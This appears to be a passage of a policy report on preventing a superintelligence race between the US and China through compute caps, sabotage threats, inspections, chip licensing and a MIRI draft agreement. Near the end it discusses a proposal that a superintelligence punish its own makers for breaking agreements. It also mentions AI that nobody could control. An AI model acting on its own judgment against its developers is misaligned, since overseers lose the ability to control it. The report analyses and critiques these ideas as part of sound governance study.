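A short lead is also less tempting. In the earlier illustration, a six-month lead was worth 30 to the faster state and keeping to the limit was worth 20. If a lead's value is proportional to its length, a two-month lead would be worth only 10, and the faster state would do better to keep to the limit even without a threat of sabotage.

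Equal caps don't guarantee equal breakout times. A state with better models and algorithms can do more with the same chips, so an equal cap might leave the leader with a breakout time of 12 months and its rival with 18. To close that gap, the leader would have to delete its best models, share its methods, or let its rival have more chips than it kept. Even to equalize computing power, the United States would have to give up about 86 percent of its AI computing power to match China, according to Bogaart and colleagues' figures.

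Sabotage threats can also protect a state when hidden chips make a cap less equal than it looked. Suppose both states appear to need 12 months to break out, but the faster state has secretly kept enough chips to finish in 6. The slower state notices in month 2 and finishes in month 14, 8 months after its rival. It needs a two-month setback after all, and it can cause one only if it has kept the ability to sabotage, in which case a single attack has an 80 percent chance of success.

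### A draft agreement with threats built in

The most detailed plan for combining caps with threats is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis wrote it with Brian Abeyta. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

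The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must hand over their code and give officials access to their data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. To stop developers from improving older models, the draft also bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

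Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

A data center with 100,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Crossing the limit wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous system, but the limit can't be enforced unless inspectors know what the big data centers are doing. The draft therefore provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declarations. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let a data center run existing models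 but make it hard to train new ones. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

These methods detect training better than they detect an intelligence recursion by existing models. In August 2025, the draft's authors thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI much through their own research. That is harder to believe after METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A version signed now would have to require either closer monitoring of what existing models do, which the authors admit would be more invasive, or that states delete some of those models.

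The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would slowly make the limits on hardware ineffective. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do work that now takes 432. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations to check that the restricted research had stopped.

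### Enforcement in the draft

A country that suspects cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a particular site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires a consensus of the agreement's executive council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centers.

No such veto applies to what the draft calls Protective Actions. A state with credible evidence of a serious violation may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. Unless time is short, it should try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. As soon as security allows, it must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The council reviews each attack afterward, but the consensus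 rule would again let the United States or China block a ruling against itself.

The outcome of a dispute between the two main powers would therefore depend on their own intelligence and weapons, much as it would under MAIM. The main improvement is that both would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation. An undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips is a much clearer red line than the start of a recursion. The promise not to retaliate might hold after a limited cyberattack, but a government would probably ignore it after missiles hit its territory.

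The draft needs these threats because its caps limit training equally but let countries keep their chips. The council may limit how many new chips countries make each year, but the United States would start with about seven times as much computing power as China and could presumably break out faster. The draft acknowledges the concern that leaving the chips in place makes breakout times too short. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and it relies on monitoring and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

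### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher had thought that to be stable, their "Threat of Sabotage" regime would need good visibility, the ability to sabotage, long breakout times, and an escalation ladder with clear ways to back down and no large jumps in severity.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much each factor matters. Without caps, a slower state that attacks every two months has about a 77 percent chance of causing enough delay. If each attack were 90 percent likely to succeed instead of 80, that chance would rise to 89 percent. Detecting the breakout a month sooner would raise it to 95 percent, because the slower state could try again if its first attack failed. Doubling the faster state's breakout time would raise it to 99.8 percent. Doubling a superpower's breakout time is surely harder than detecting a breakout a month sooner, but the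 example suggests that a slower state should care about both, as well as the skill of its hackers.

Barnett and Scher suggest ways to improve all of these conditions. States could allow monitoring modeled on the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. They could ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers or deleting models that can automate AI research, though it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model. Barnett and Scher also ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

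They also see problems that better conditions might not solve. Each act of sabotage could teach the victim how to block the next one, until no methods were left. And a deterrence regime aimed at preventing domination wouldn't stop two countries that trusted each other from rushing to build superintelligence for economic reasons. The draft agreement would forbid this because it bans the dangerous system no matter who builds it.

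Barnett and Scher say the regime would resemble the international halt they prefer if states adopted enough of these measures. A state that starts with threats may therefore need caps to make its threats reliable, just as the draft needs threats to make its caps reliable.

### How caps make sabotage easier

Caps make sabotage easier by keeping the targets together. The draft would let officials order a country to move its chips into fewer facilities, partly because "consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary." It also bans research into training AI across scattered sites to evade the rules. Dispersing chips is one of the leader's best defenses against sabotage, but under these rules it would be a violation that others could see before the breakout began.

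A state could still hide chips, but a breakout using only those chips would be slow. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100s, but clusters below 100 might be very hard to find. Suppose the faster state in the worked example hid a tenth of its chips and used only those. If its speed were proportional to the number of chips, its breakout would take 60 months instead of 6. Even if the slower state took four years to notice before starting its own breakout, it would finish only six months behind. A much better algorithm would invalidate this calculation, which is one reason the draft restricts research.

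With good monitoring, a cheater would therefore have to choose between a fast breakout in data centers full of inspectors and a slow one in secret. The slower state could handle either much better than a fast, secret breakout. But the leader would give up its head start and make its remaining chips easier to attack. It might accept only if the arrangement protected it from something it feared more, such as a rival's secret project or an AI that nobody could control.

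### How standing threats can damage inspections

Reporting data centers to inspectors also makes them easier to attack. Under the draft, each country would report the location, type and number of its chips every 90 days. The coalition's technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, which are the two most able to attack the sites. A country that feared an attack would have good reason to leave a few data centers out of its reports, even if it had no plans to cheat.

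The draft cites the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as a precedent for enforcement, but they are also a warning, because bombing Iraq left the attackers knowing much less about its weapons program, as happened with Iran after June 2025. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998 after it obstructed the inspectors, who had left just before the bombing. UN weapons inspectors did not return for nearly four years. Soon after the bombing, press reports revealed that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's government.

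States could reduce this damage by promising never to attack a declared data center while inspectors have full access to it. A data center would then be safer from attack if its owner declared it than if its owner hid it. If the owner threw out the inspectors, the protection would end and everyone would know why. The draft goes partway by allowing attacks only on violators and requiring the attacks to stop once the danger has passed. An explicit guarantee would do more to reassure a country thinking of hiding chips, though its rival might still break the guarantee in a war over something else.

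### Joint off-switches

States could also agree on a way to shut down each other's chips without bombing or hacking them. The notes to the draft agreement describe kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and a licensing system in which chips would need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The draft requires neither, but it lists remote deactivation as a possible tool for inspectors.

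Licensing has two advantages over a kill switch. A chip's owner could try to block a shutdown signal, but a chip that needs a license stops working if no renewal arrives. A refusal to renew is also reversible, so a mistake does much less harm. In the earlier example, a slower state that valued stopping a breakout ten times as much as it feared a mistaken attack had reason to act at any probability of a breakout above 9 percent. If a mistaken refusal were one tenth as harmful as a mistaken attack, the state could act at about 1 percent, with much less risk of war.

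Suppose the faster state's chips need a new license every month. The slower state detects a breakout in month 2 and refuses the next renewal, so the project stops in month 3. If the faster state needs eight months to break the locks or find other chips, the slower state gets the delay it needs, even if the faster state's breakout time is 6 months and its own is 18.

Locks that a superpower can't remove would be hard to make. The draft cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and suggests that adding them to existing chips might take one or two years if countries already knew where the chips were. A state planning a breakout could start trying to remove the locks well in advance, and any hidden chips might have none. Either country might also be tempted to switch off the other's AI during a crisis over Taiwan. Making a refusal expire after a few weeks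 unless inspectors find a violation would limit this danger, but the inspectors would have to work quickly.

### Whether threats or inspections should come first

Hendrycks and Khoja want to begin with threats. They expect deterrence to start with each state's own spies and hackers and "mature into a system of international verification." They argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

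MIRI's governance team agrees that enforcement is needed. In a post about countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, it warns that members with their own chips may abandon the agreement and race if they aren't sure anyone can stop a rogue project. This is a good argument for backing caps with threats, but it doesn't support making those threats before a state can see its rival's progress.

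In one possible path in the draft agreement, the United States and China would start with joint declarations, then set up secure channels, tell each other where their data centers are and give notice of large training runs. Limits would follow, along with tests of inspection methods. The use of force, through Protective Actions, would come only with the full agreement.

The two approaches conflict almost immediately. In one of the first declarations, states would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, including power grids. But Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects, and a data center's power supply is an obvious target. States could exempt power plants that serve only data centers from the promise, but few data centers have their own plant.

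MIRI's David Abecassis proposed setting red lines early, at the manufacture or concentration of chips. This offers a compromise because threats would then accompany the caps. The draft agreement, which he helped write, treats a large undeclared cluster as a violation in itself. The slower state could respond before a breakout began, perhaps with sanctions, when its rival had less to gain by resisting.

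Abecassis also wants research on combining threats with rewards, such as a share in the benefits of AI. MIRI's governance team suggests giving countries that join the coalition access to its computing clusters. Rewards like these would make restraint more valuable, so a weaker threat could deter a breakout.

### Punishment by the AI itself

A winner could ignore most punishments, so *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes one it could not ignore, imposed by the superintelligence it had just built. Governments, companies and the public would declare that anyone who breaks an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained by it. This declaration would end up in the training data of future AI systems. A superintelligence with broadly human values might then punish its makers for cheating or refuse to reward them.

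Suppose a successful breakout is worth 100 to the faster state, but would leave it 50 worse off if its AI punished it. Let *m* be the chance that the AI does so. With a 64 percent chance of sabotage and no other punishment, restraint is the better choice if

0.36 × (100 − 150*m*) < 20

which holds when *m* is above about 30 percent. Without sabotage, *m* would have to be above 53 percent. Even an uncertain punisher could therefore help, especially alongside other threats.

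An obvious objection is that the cheater would train its AI to be loyal. Manheim answers that an AI with no respect for agreements would be untrustworthy, so building one would be disastrous for its makers. That may be true, but a government that wanted to dominate its rivals might want an AI that obeyed it even when that meant breaking agreements. An AI might also be unable to tell who cheated first, especially if its makers controlled what it read. Manheim claims only that the declaration would shift incentives "at least marginally," and it would take almost no effort to make. But it would not give the slower state any more time, so it could supplement caps and sabotage threats but not replace them.

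### US-China talks since September 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these problems but have not agreed to limit AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

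In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week after the speech, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

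These steps resemble the early stages laid out in the draft agreement. A working channel could help a government explain an accident before its rival mistook it for an attack. Shared testing methods might eventually help the two countries agree on which models are too dangerous. But a state deliberately breaking out would not report it, so the channel would do little to help the slower state detect a breakout sooner. It would also leave both countries' chips and breakout times unchanged.
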